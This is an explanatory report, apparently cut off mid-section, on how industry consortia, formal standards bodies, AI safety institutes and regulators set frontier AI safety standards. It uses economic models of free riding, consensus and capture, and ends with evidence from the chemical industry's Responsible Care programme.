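# Industry consortia as setters of AI safety standards, and the role of safety institutes and regulators

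## What consortia, safety institutes and regulators do in setting AI standards

An AI safety standard describes in writing how a developer should build, test or release an AI system to limit the harm it can do. Most are voluntary. Firms, engineers' associations and national standards bodies write them, and governments sometimes help draft them or later cite them in law. Standards are hardest to set for frontier AI, a term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and for the firms that build them. Few companies build such models, so the firms that would have to obey a rule hold much of the knowledge needed to write it well.

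Competing developers have responded by writing safety practices together. An industry consortium is a body that firms found and fund for this kind of joint work. Its most ambitious product would be a minimum standard, a written level of safety practice that every participating firm should meet. Publishing a standard does not ensure that firms follow it. Adoption is a firm's promise to follow the standard, while adherence is doing what it requires over time, so a firm can adopt a testing rule and later skip the tests.

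### Who pays, who votes and who can compel

Several other kinds of organization also help set standards, and newcomers can easily confuse them with consortia. They differ from consortia in how they are funded, who votes and what legal power they have.

| Body | Who pays | Who votes | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium | Member firms | Mostly member firms | Nothing by law; at most it can expel a member |
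| Formal standards body (ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC) | Sales of standards, among other income | National delegations | Nothing, unless a law refers to the standard |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Member firms | Its board, under its own charter | Obedience from members, through penalties |
| AI safety institute | Taxpayers | Nobody; officials decide | Usually nothing |
| Regulator | Taxpayers or fees on industry | Nobody or a commission; officials decide under a statute | Obedience from every firm the law covers |

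The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private institutions in which national delegations have equal votes. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) counted 39 participating and 26 observing members on their joint AI committee, and 31 published AI standards. CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts, are responsible for drafting standards to support the European Union's AI Act, and the EU's AI Office oversees that work. Fort describes decisions in both formal bodies and consortia as industry-led and consensus-driven. The two therefore differ more in who casts the final vote than in who supplies the drafters.

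A self-regulatory organisation is also private and funded by its members, but it enforces the rules it writes. In the United States, it usually works under a government supervisor. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority disciplines brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, usually without power to make rules. A regulator is a public authority that can make or enforce binding rules. A regulator or a law can also give official recognition to a standard written by someone else, so that following it counts towards meeting a legal duty or earns the firm some other benefit.

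### The main bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit that identifies best practices, supports standards development and helps firms and governments share information, chiefly about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. Member firms fund it through fees, and a board of their representatives oversees it. At its launch, the Forum also promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but its current outline of its governance mentions only the executive director and the members' board. The Forum's *Membership* criteria require applicants to show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, which excludes almost everyone who might speak for the public.

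MLCommons is a broader engineering consortium, with more than 125 members, that builds benchmarks (common tests for comparing AI systems). Voting rights depend on the type of member. According to the dues listed in MLCommons' *Get Involved* in 2025, a large company paid $90,000 a year, plus a joining fee of the same size, and had a vote. A large government agency paid the same but had no vote, while a university professor had a vote and paid nothing. A separate group within MLCommons works on AI safety tests and, as MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* explains, welcomes volunteers without experience. An engineer from Google and a computer scientist from Eindhoven University of Technology chair the group.

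The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, created the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. It announced the consortium in 2023 and brought in more than 280 organisations. The NIST membership list includes Amazon, Anthropic and Apple, as well as universities and civil society groups such as Black in AI. Members of the original consortium each signed a research agreement with NIST and paid $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and widened its brief to include innovation and the promotion of American AI technology.

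Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading AI models before and after release. By its own account, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the technology secretary renamed it. Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better fitted its work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the prime minister merged with the business department in July 2026, as reported in Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office.

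The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST. In 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* tasked it with helping industry develop voluntary standards, making voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluating risks to national security. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two weeks before that report, President Trump had signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Most documents about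 the centre's work on standards predate the latest change and call it CAISI.

The centre's tasks stayed almost word for word the same after its last renaming. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among them guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and working for US dominance of international standards. The centre therefore does not simply represent the public. Its officials bring to drafting committees technical knowledge, an interest in national security and a mandate to promote American firms' commercial interests. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

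### From proposal to practice

Suppose someone proposes a rule that developers must test every new frontier model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, finish the tests at least 30 days before release, and withhold the model if the result crosses a stated danger level. This rule would go through the ordinary steps.

A public official can take part in several roles. An observer attends and may speak but has no vote. An adviser gives the voting members evidence or suggested wording. A voting member can vote for or against the text. A chair runs the meetings and judges when the group has dealt with an objection. An approver does not draft the text but decides whether the finished version takes effect or receives official recognition.

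The rule needs a sponsor, because members choose what a consortium works on, and ISO and IEC committees, as Fort points out, respond to proposals their members have approved rather than setting their own agenda. To get the rule before an ISO or IEC committee, a safety institute would have to persuade its national standards body to propose it. NIST can also introduce text through a task group in its consortium, which uses input from interested parties to write preliminary texts that NIST calls "zero drafts". These then go into the standards process led by the private sector. The public agency thus helps write the first version, which is an advantage because later participants tend to amend the existing text.

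The rule would then go to a working group, the committee that drafts a standard before the wider body approves it. The group would have to decide whether "every new frontier model" includes a small update to an old model or a model that the firm uses only internally, whether the firm or an outsider runs the tests, and whether the text should read "shall" or "should". A company with a launch date has a reason to want fewer than 30 days. Fort separates process standards, which set out what an organisation must do, from measurement and testing standards, which set out how to get a result. The imaginary rule needs both. Some of the difficulty is scientific, because a duty to test is worth little if nobody agrees on a test that can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

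An institute's staff could be most useful at this point, because an institute that has tested models from several developers may know whether 30 days is enough, while a single firm knows mainly its own case. How they can take part varies a great deal, though. Under the ISO system, each country is represented by one institution, so an institute's staff would advise that body or be nominated as technical experts. Fort adds that experts in the working group should set national interests aside. At MLCommons, a government observer cannot vote but has the other benefits of full membership, including the opportunity to chair a working group.

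Next the group circulates its draft for comment. Outsiders can object at this stage without holding a seat, and a regulator that does not want to look like a co-author may prefer this route. Consortia also comment on government work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* include its comments on NIST's guidance about the misuse of AI models and on NIST's outline for a testing standard. Readers can compare written comments with the final text to see whose requests it includes.

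Approval normally requires consensus, meaning that a text passes only if no important participant sustains an objection. Consensus need not mean unanimity, and US law has its own test of what makes a consensus body. The rule gives large developers considerable leverage. If a leading firm accepts a draft's tests but not its duty to hold a model back, the group can drop the duty or keep it and risk having no standard. A public official who counts as an important participant can use the same leverage to oppose a weak text, but an official who joins the consensus may lend a government's name to one. Much depends on the chair, who must judge which participants are important and whether an objection still stands.

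ISO and IEC earn royalties from the standards they publish and keep most of them behind a paywall, so a citizen might have to buy a standard to find out what it requires. In a self-regulatory organisation, a government supervisor may have to approve a standard before it binds anyone.

Each developer then decides whether to adopt the rule, typically by writing it into its own safety policy. A consortium cannot force a developer to do this, but a regulator can encourage it by officially recognizing the standard, for instance by accepting the 30-day tests as partial proof that a firm has met a legal duty of care. Legislators can go further and refer to the standard in a statute, which makes wording agreed among competitors binding on people who had no part in writing it.

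Checking whether firms follow a standard is a separate job from setting it, and membership of a respected body is no substitute for that check. NIST's research agreement limits members to a fixed public statement about their participation. The wording, reproduced in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, includes a disclaimer that NIST does not endorse any product. Safety institutes do test models, but they depend on the firms' cooperation. The British institute relies on access that developers give it before release, and its American counterpart relies on voluntary agreements. Even a thorough test may show that a model can help with a weapon but not whether the developer finished its own tests 30 days ahead, or what it did with the results. Somebody has to inspect the firm's records to find that out.

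Finally, the rule needs periodic revision. ISO and IEC committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can start sooner. For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. By that definition, the frontier could change several times within one five-year cycle, so anyone writing a biological test in the first year would have to guess what models will be like by the end of the cycle.

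### What would count as success

A consortium is better judged by its public-interest outcomes than by its members, meetings and documents, which can all exist without making the world safer. Public-interest outcomes are effects on people outside the firms, namely less risk to others, open information, and a market that rivals can enter. For the imaginary rule, that means asking whether developers hold back or fix dangerous models they would otherwise have released, whether outsiders can read the rule and learn the results, and whether a small competitor can afford to comply. These aims can conflict. Publishing every detail of a biological test might help the people the test is meant to stop, and an expensive test might reduce risk while shutting out newcomers.

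The opposite danger is capture, in which a standard or public body comes to serve the interests of the firms it is meant to restrain. If the rule were captured, it might require only the tests that the largest developers already run. Fort sees a risk of capture in the ISO system because national standards bodies mostly lack deep expertise in AI and gather the views of domestic stakeholders. To counter this, Fort proposes that safety institutes advise the national bodies. This works only if the institutes are independent of the firms, even though they need the firms' permission to test their models.

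Three questions remain open. Can groups of competing developers set minimum standards for frontier AI that firms adopt and keep? Why does it matter whether national regulators regard those standards as legitimate? Does giving a safety institute a seat make the standards better for the public?

The evidence on industry consortia is uneven and comes from four kinds of source. Formal models show when rivals would gain from keeping an agreement, but they rely on assumptions about costs and detection that AI firms may not fit. Statistical studies of voluntary programmes in other industries measure what members did, though their main difficulty is that cleaner or safer firms may be the ones that join. Case histories from industries such as nuclear power and aviation show how inspection, insurance or the threat of regulation worked in practice, but they are few, and each industry differs from AI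 in ways that could matter. The record of the AI consortia covers AI firms directly, but only for a few years, and much of it comes from the firms themselves.

Legal texts show what a firm gains by following a standard, but not whether the standard is good. Drafting records come closest to isolating a public official's effect, because successive versions show what changed after the official spoke, but stronger wording does not necessarily make a model safer. A 2026 plan for a frontier AI standards authority can be assessed only on its design, including who would appoint its board, who would fund it and who could overrule it.

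## Formal models of when rival firms agree on a standard and keep to it

Following a safety standard costs a firm money, and some of the benefit goes to rivals that do not follow it. If one developer's model helped somebody carry out a serious attack, customers and legislators would probably turn against the whole industry, so every developer gains when the others are careful. Economists call a firm that gets this benefit without sharing the cost a free rider. They have studied free riding mostly among polluting factories, financial firms and makers of communications equipment, and their models apply to frontier AI only as far as the assumptions fit.

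### Three firms and a costly promise

Suppose three AI developers have promised to follow the same standard. Complying costs each firm $10 million a year. Each firm that complies also makes an industry-wide disaster less likely, which saves each of the three firms $4 million a year in expected losses. If all three comply, each saves $12 million, spends $10 million and comes out $2 million ahead. The table gives one firm's annual gain or loss, in millions of dollars, depending on what its two rivals do.

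| | Neither rival complies | One rival complies | Both rivals comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm complies | −6 | −2 | 2 |
| The firm does not comply | 0 | 4 | 8 |

In every column, the firm is better off by 6 if it does not comply, because it keeps the 10 and loses only the 4 that its own compliance would have saved it. All three firms can work this out, so none complies and each gets 0, although each would get 2 if all complied. The firms would willingly adopt the standard but would not adhere to it, because there is no penalty for breaking a promise in this example.

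Now suppose a regulator officially recognizes the standard. Recognition is worth r to each firm that complies and nothing to the others. Complying now changes a firm's profit by 4 − 10 + r, so it pays when r exceeds 6.

A firm usually has to spend the money before it knows whether the regulator will accept the standard. If recognition is worth 15 and the firm expects it with probability p, complying pays when 15p exceeds the cost of 6, or when p exceeds 0.4. A firm that puts the chance at 50 percent will comply, and one that puts it at 30 percent will not, even though both face the same standard and cost. A regulator's view of a standard can therefore affect adherence before the regulator has inspected any firm. Firms become less likely to comply when something makes them doubt that recognition will come, such as a regulator's complaint that the drafting excluded outsiders or an election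 that may replace the officials in charge.

A developer that sells in several countries can add up what each regulator offers. If recognition is worth 4 in one country and 5 in another, neither alone is enough to make a firm comply, but a firm that expects both will.

All this assumes that the regulator can tell which firms comply. Suppose instead that a firm can falsely claim to comply, and that an inspector catches the false claim with probability d and withdraws the recognition. A firm then does better by complying only if 15 × p × d exceeds 6. If firms put the chance of recognition at 80 percent, inspectors must catch more than half of the false claims. If the regulator recognizes any firm that signs the standard and never checks, d is zero, and even very valuable recognition gives a firm no reason to do more than sign.

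Firms that deal with one another year after year can also discipline each other. They might agree that everyone complies until somebody cheats, after which nobody complies again. A cheat then gets 8 once and 0 from then on, while an honest firm gets 2 every year. If a firm values a dollar next year at a fraction δ of a dollar now, compliance is worth 2/(1 − δ) to it, which is at least 8 when δ is 0.75 or more. If cheating takes two years to detect, the cheat gets 8 twice and the threshold rises to about 0.87. A developer that thinks its survival depends on the next model release may well value the future less than that. The punishment is also bad for the public, because every firm abandons its precautions.

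The example also assumes that firms are identical and care only about average gains. A developer with so much business at stake that its own compliance saved it 11 would comply without recognition. The figures cover only the firms' losses. If each firm that complied saved people outside the industry another 20, society would gain 22 from each one, but the firms' own calculation would not change.

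### Voluntary programmes as clubs

A firm's reward for complying can come from a better reputation instead of from a regulator. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski apply club theory to voluntary environmental programmes, mainly ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a firm's effect on the environment. A club gives its members a benefit that they can share without using it up and that it can deny to outsiders. For a "green club", that benefit is mainly a good reputation with customers, neighbours and officials. In the three-firm example, a reputation worth more than 6 would have the same effect as official recognition.

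A club's requirements have to be strict enough to justify its good reputation but not so burdensome that firms won't join. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe this tension as inherent in all clubs. They also note Potoski and Prakash's point that the benefit to society depends on both the number of members and what the club requires of them.

In the three-firm example, suppose membership is worth 4 to one firm and 7 to each of the others. Under the original standard, complying has a net cost of 6, so two firms join and together they save every firm 8. A standard half as demanding costs a member 5, and each member's compliance saves every firm 2, so the net cost is 3. All three firms now join, but the total saving to each falls to 6. Because full membership can do less good, the number of leading developers that have signed is not a sound basis for judging an AI consortium.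 With other numbers the weaker standard could save firms more, so researchers have to measure what members of real programmes do.

A club also has to expel members that break its standard, or at least expose them. Otherwise a firm can benefit from the club's reputation without following the standard, and that reputation loses its value once outsiders notice.

### The threat of a law

Firms may also restrain themselves because they fear legislation. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) first models a regulator and a single polluter. If the polluter believes that a law costing it 100 has a 30 percent chance of passing, it should be willing to spend up to 30 to prevent the law. In the single-firm model, there is always an agreement that suits both sides, and it is generally stricter when the law is more likely to pass. When the model includes more firms,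 free riding makes an agreement less likely.

An agreement can hold even when some firms free ride. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, describe two identical factories that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 to 16 and will tax both factories at $4 a unit if they do not reach that target themselves. If both take part, each cuts 2 units and earns $96. If only one takes part, it must cut all 4 units and earns $84, while the other earns $100. If neither takes part, each earns $64 after the tax.

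One factory therefore makes the whole cut while the other does nothing. The first would rather have $84 than $64, and the second would rather have $100 than $96. They meet the target, but at a higher cost than necessary, because one deep cut costs more than two shallow ones. Their combined profit before tax is $184, compared with $192 if the regulator had imposed the tax. With a harder target of 12 units, a factory that takes part alone earns $36, the same as it would earn under the tax, so both may also do nothing and let the regulator impose the tax.

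The result differs from the first example because each participating factory knows that the deal will collapse without it. The three AI developers would be in a similar position if legislators promised to pass a law that would cost each firm a net 15 unless at least two of them complied. If two complied, neither would stop, because that would trigger the law, and the third would have no reason to start. But if nobody complied, no firm could prevent the law by acting alone, so the industry could also remain in that position. The economist David McEvoy points out that, in theory, firms that can opt out of such a coalition should hurry to be among the first to do so, leaving those that haven't yet decided to pay.

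The factory model assumes that emissions add up, so an extra cut by one factory makes up for another's failure. This assumption fits AI badly, because two developers that test their models carefully cannot undo a third's release of a dangerous model. An agreement that only some factories join could still meet a pollution target, but a similar agreement among AI developers could leave much of the risk in place.

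*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a threat of regulation that comes from consumers, who must pay to organize before they can press for it. Firms can prevent a campaign by making enough voluntary improvements that it is no longer worth the cost. For example, suppose a full law is worth 12 to consumers and a campaign to get it costs them 5. Firms need only provide improvements worth 7, since a campaign would then gain consumers just 5 more. The consumers are no worse off than if they had fought for the law, and the firms avoid part of the cost of complying with it. If organizing cost 11, however, improvements worth only 1 would be enough to stop the campaign. Maxwell and colleagues give conditions under which this kind of self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. They also found that factories reduced toxic releases where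 membership of conservation groups, their measure of the threat, had grown.

When the threat of regulation leads firms to act voluntarily, their action can weaken that threat. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A consortium that includes all the leading AI developers might therefore be both the most credible kind and the most likely to make a law seem unnecessary.

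Legislators may also be open to lobbying, which makes the law they threaten too weak. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) analyses agreements that firms make under such a threat and that can't be fully enforced. In the model, these agreements never reach the best level of protection, but they sometimes do better than the law that the lobbied legislature would have passed. Whether a voluntary AI standard is good enough may therefore depend on whether it is compared with an ideal statute or with one that could realistically pass.

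### How strict a standard can consensus produce?

So far the firms have only had to accept or reject an existing standard. If they write the standard themselves, they also have to agree on how strict to make it.

In a simple example, strictness is measured on a scale where 0 means no standard. A lenient firm wants 2, a moderate firm wants 5 and a strict firm wants 8. Each firm judges a proposal only by how far it is from the firm's preferred level, accepts when indifferent, and can veto. If the firms fail to agree, there is no standard.

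The lenient firm's ideal standard is 2, so it considers a standard of 4 as good as no standard (0) and will veto anything higher. The moderate firm would accept a standard as high as 10 and the strict firm one as high as 16. Both want a standard above 4, but the unanimity rule lets the lenient firm block it.

Adding a public member who wants 9 and also has a veto, perhaps an official from a safety institute, leaves the limit at 4. The official can threaten to block a weak text, but a veto only brings back 0, which is further from 9 than any proposed text. The other members know this, so they have no reason to give way.

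A legal fallback changes what happens after a veto. Suppose a law will set strictness at 6 if the committee fails to agree, and everyone believes it will. The lenient and moderate firms would then veto anything above 6, and the strict firm would veto anything below it, so only a standard of 6 can pass. This is stricter than anything the firms would have agreed on alone, and it does not depend on the official's vote.

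Other fallbacks lead to less obvious results.

| Fallback if talks fail | What the three firms can agree on | What they can agree on with the public member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no standard) | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| 1 (a weak law) | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 6 (a fairly strict law) | 6 only | 6 only |
| 10 (a law stricter than anyone wants) | 6 to 10 | 8 to 10 |

A weak law lowers the limit from 4 to 3, because the lenient firm is already closer to its ideal and will concede less. A very strict law gives the official's veto some force, because all the members want to escape a law of 10 and the official can block any standard below 8. In this example, a public member's vote is most useful when the members would face a strict law if they failed to agree.

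Members also have to believe the law will pass. If they think a law requiring 6 has only a 50% chance of passing, and that there will be no standard otherwise, they can agree on anything from 3 to 5.

When several texts could pass, the outcome depends heavily on who writes the proposal. With no background law, a lenient firm that could make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal would propose 2, and an official in the same position would propose 4. The proposer's advantage is smaller in real committees because they amend drafts, but it suggests that NIST's practice of preparing zero drafts could matter more than a vote.

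Changing the assumptions can raise the limit in several ways:

- **Less than unanimity.** If the chair decided that the lenient firm was not an important participant, the moderate firm would set the limit, at 10. But nobody could make the lenient firm adopt the result, and its rivals would face a free rider again.
- **Side payments.** Moving the text from 4 to 5 costs the lenient firm 1 and benefits the moderate and strict firms by 1 each. They could compensate the lenient firm and still gain. Going beyond 5 would cost the lenient and moderate firms more in total than the strict firm gained, so with only these three firms paying, bargaining would stop there.
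- **Reputation.** If customers would punish the lenient firm for blocking a safety standard, and the punishment hurt it as much as 2 steps on the scale, the firm would accept anything up to 6.
- **New information.** Perhaps the lenient firm wants 2 because it thinks that the danger is small. If test results persuaded it that 4 was right, it would accept anything up to 8.

New information is probably the most promising of these for a safety institute. An official who brings results from several developers' models could double the limit in this example without having a vote. But the results would have to convince the most reluctant firm, because persuading only the moderate or the strict firm would not change the limit.

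### Waiting for the other side to give in

Real committees take time to agree, and under consensus a member that can wait longer has an advantage, because it can often hold up a text by continuing to object. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model the process as a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by waiting and each hopes the other will give in first.

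In one model, two firms sponsor rival proposals, and each knows the quality of only its own. When one firm concedes, both receive payoffs proportional to the quality of the winning proposal, but the winner's payoff is larger. A firm with a weak proposal has less to gain by holding out, so it concedes earlier. The better proposal therefore wins, but only after a delay.

The length of the delay depends on what Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest, v = (W − L)/L, where W is a firm's payoff from winning and L is its payoff from losing. If the two payoffs are equal, v is zero and the firms settle at once on the better proposal. In one of their examples, where proposal quality follows a Pareto distribution with a dispersion parameter of 1, waiting for a firm with a median-quality proposal to give in destroys about 16 percent of the standard's value if winning pays one and a half times as much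 as losing, and half if it pays three times as much.

Farrell and Simcoe suggest letting a neutral participant break the deadlock, even one who knows nothing about the quality of the proposals. With the same distribution, the neutral participant should let the contest run its course when the winner gains one and a half times as much as the loser, but should choose at random immediately when the winner gains three times as much. A government agency could play this part by setting a deadline and promising to accept any consensus the industry reached by then, but otherwise to make the choice itself. The tie-breaker is useful because it can end the talks with a decision, whereas the public member who wants 9 could only end them without one.

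The model assumes that both firms prefer either proposal to having no standard. That is reasonable for plugs or modems, since incompatible equipment is worth little. But a developer that does not want a rule on dangerous models gains from every month of delay and may never have a reason to concede. A deadline then helps only if a rule follows once the deadline passes.

Waiting may also favour the wrong proposal. Farrell and Simcoe note that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so large firms may win by holding out longer. They also describe committees that ended a deadlock by leaving the choice open, such as one that put both competing modem protocols into its standard. Engineers can often build a converter between two protocols, but if a safety standard lets firms choose between a demanding test and an easy one, many will choose the easy one and can still say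 that they follow the standard.

### Choosing a friendly forum

A firm that dislikes one committee may be able to take its proposal to another. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, study this choice for the sponsor of an idea, who needs an outside certifier to persuade users to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much they sympathize with the sponsor and how much they care about quality for users. A friendlier certifier asks for fewer changes, but its approval is less convincing to users.

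The sponsor of a standard picks the friendliest certifier whose approval will still persuade users. If the standard is already attractive, a friendly certifier is enough and the sponsor concedes almost nothing, while a weaker standard needs a tougher certifier. The choice of a friendly certifier may therefore be a sign of a good standard. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found patterns consistent with this among real organizations. Those that leaned towards sponsors required fewer concessions from them, and the standards they received tended to be of higher quality. Lerner and Tirole also find that for mildly attractive standards, regulation cannot improve on the sponsor's choice of certifier, and that for attractive ones, partial regulation makes society worse off.

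This fairly optimistic conclusion depends on users who suffer from poor quality and can refuse to adopt the standard. A business that buys an AI system may care a great deal about its reliability but much less about whether a stranger could use it to attack somebody else. The people who might be attacked do not choose the certifier or the product, so they cannot reject a weak standard. A regulator that decides whether to recognize the standard could reject it for them. If the regulator accepted any consortium's standard, developers would have good reason to choose the consortium friendliest to them. But if the regulator accepted only standards that met its own test, even the friendliest consortium that could persuade it might be demanding.

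### Capture, and whether a supervisor can prevent it

Capture can happen without bribery or even bad faith. In the *Antitrust Law Journal*, Cooper, Pautler and Zywicki summarize the economic theory of regulation, which holds that regulation tends to favour businesses over consumers because a few businesses can organize more easily than many consumers can. Their example is rules against the unauthorized practice of law, which protect lawyers from competition at their clients' expense.

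Suppose a lax clause in a safety standard would save each of three developers $10 million and cost each of 100 million people $1. The public would lose $100 million and the developers would gain only $30 million. But each developer has good reason to send someone to every meeting, and no member of the public will attend to save $1. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that taking part costs a medium or large company $50,000 a year for each standards body, and they suggest that such costs leave committees with too many firms that have a strong interest in a particular outcome. A public official who attends will hear mostly from those firms, and may need them for data and access to models. The result can be a standard that is too weak, or one that only large firms can afford to meet.

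The usual reply is that an industry can regulate itself under government oversight. Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty built a model of this for self-regulatory organisations in finance. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) describes the model and tests it in the laboratory. In the model, agents invest money for clients and can cheat them by under-reporting returns and keeping the difference. The self-regulatory organisation decides how often to investigate, and because it serves the agents, it investigates rarely. Clients therefore have to pay the agents large success fees to keep them honest.

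The model then adds a government that can also investigate and punish. Its investigations cost more, but it decides last, after seeing what the organisation has done. In Van Koten and Ortmann's baseline version, the organisation can investigate none, 32 percent or 67 percent of suspicious reports. Without a government, it does best at 32 percent, where it earns 17 points. With a government, it would earn only 10 points at that rate, because the government would add investigations of its own. If the organisation investigates 67 percent instead, it earns 11 points and the government does not step in. The threat of government investigation alone therefore roughly doubles how much the industry polices itself. Van Koten and Ortmann report that their experimental subjects' choices supported the model's predictions.

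The response depends on what kind of government body is monitoring. The government in this model can investigate firms and fine them, while an AI safety institute usually can do neither. An institute might still help a regulator that has those powers, because the cost of investigating affects how much the regulator can credibly threaten. When Van Koten and Ortmann raise the government's cost per investigation from 40 to 55 points, the rate of industry checks needed to keep the government from investigating falls from 67 to 54 percent. If an institute's tests made a regulator's inspections cheaper, that rate would rise again, and the industry would do more checking of its own.

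Even a powerful supervisor cannot always prevent harmful agreements. Lars Gårn Hansen modelled voluntary agreements with polluting industries and found that some raise firms' costs and leave society worse off. Giving the legislature an effective veto over the agreements made this less likely but did not rule it out. An industry's own investigations can also weaken the discipline that clients impose. In DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, clients can punish an agent for a bad result by taking their business elsewhere. The threat of investigation by a self-regulatory organisation can weaken that punishment, which benefits agents and leaves clients worse off. Something similar could happen in AI if customers stopped scrutinising developers that had a consortium's approval.

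The supervisor may also be captured. It faces the same few well-organized firms and the same scattered public as the committee it oversees, and it probably knows less about the technology than the firms do. Separate funding, its own technical staff and a duty to publish its reasons would make capture harder, because the supervisor would not depend on the firms and outsiders could check its decisions.

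## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes in other industries

Most of these models predict that firms will do less than they promise unless somebody checks. Researchers have tested that prediction mainly on American chemical plants. Since 1987, plants above a modest size have had to report their toxic emissions every year to the US government, so researchers can compare members of a voluntary programme with non-members on the same measure.

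Firms that join a voluntary programme usually already differ from those that stay out. A company that was about to install cleaner equipment anyway may join because joining requires little extra work, and its later improvement will make the programme look effective. A company with a poor record may join for protection from its critics and make the programme look useless or even harmful. Researchers rarely know in advance which way this self-selection will bias their results. They have four main ways of dealing with it.

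| Method | What researchers compare | What can still mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects | Each firm with itself, before and after it joined or left | Few firms may join or leave, and something else may change at the same time |
| Matching | Members with non-members that look similar in the data | Differences that nobody recorded |
| Instrumental variable | Firms that some outside circumstance pushed towards joining, and firms that it did not | The circumstance may affect the outcome directly |
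| Difference-in-differences | The change among members and the change among non-members over the same years | Another event may affect only one group |

### Responsible Care before outside audits

Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe. The US chemical industry was one of them. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

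Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They required firms to keep reducing waste and emissions, but each firm chose its own targets. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

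King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry. Each plant's score was the difference between that estimate and its reported emissions.

Large firms and firms with well-known names were more likely to be members. So were firms that polluted more than others of their size and type. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this kind of adverse selection, in which a programme attracts the worst performers, among the main challenges for self-regulation. In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes and found that adverse selection was a danger where a code had no explicit penalties.

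After 1990, members' scores improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members' scores. This gap was fairly small, since the standard deviation of firms' annual changes was about 0.4. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, but that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

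They also compared the years before and after the programme began. The annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by only about 2, and a similar gap remained with fixed effects. They suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

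Over the same period, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Anyone who looked only at members could easily credit a programme with a fall like that. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) gives a 6 percent reduction in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but without a figure for non-members, readers cannot tell how much of that reduction the programme caused.

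Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed self-selection more directly, with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. A firm joins Responsible Care as a whole, so conditions at one plant can affect whether its other plants are members. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the company, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes part of the programme too. The pressure in New Jersey should not otherwise change what the Louisiana plant emits. They used such conditions as instrumental variables.

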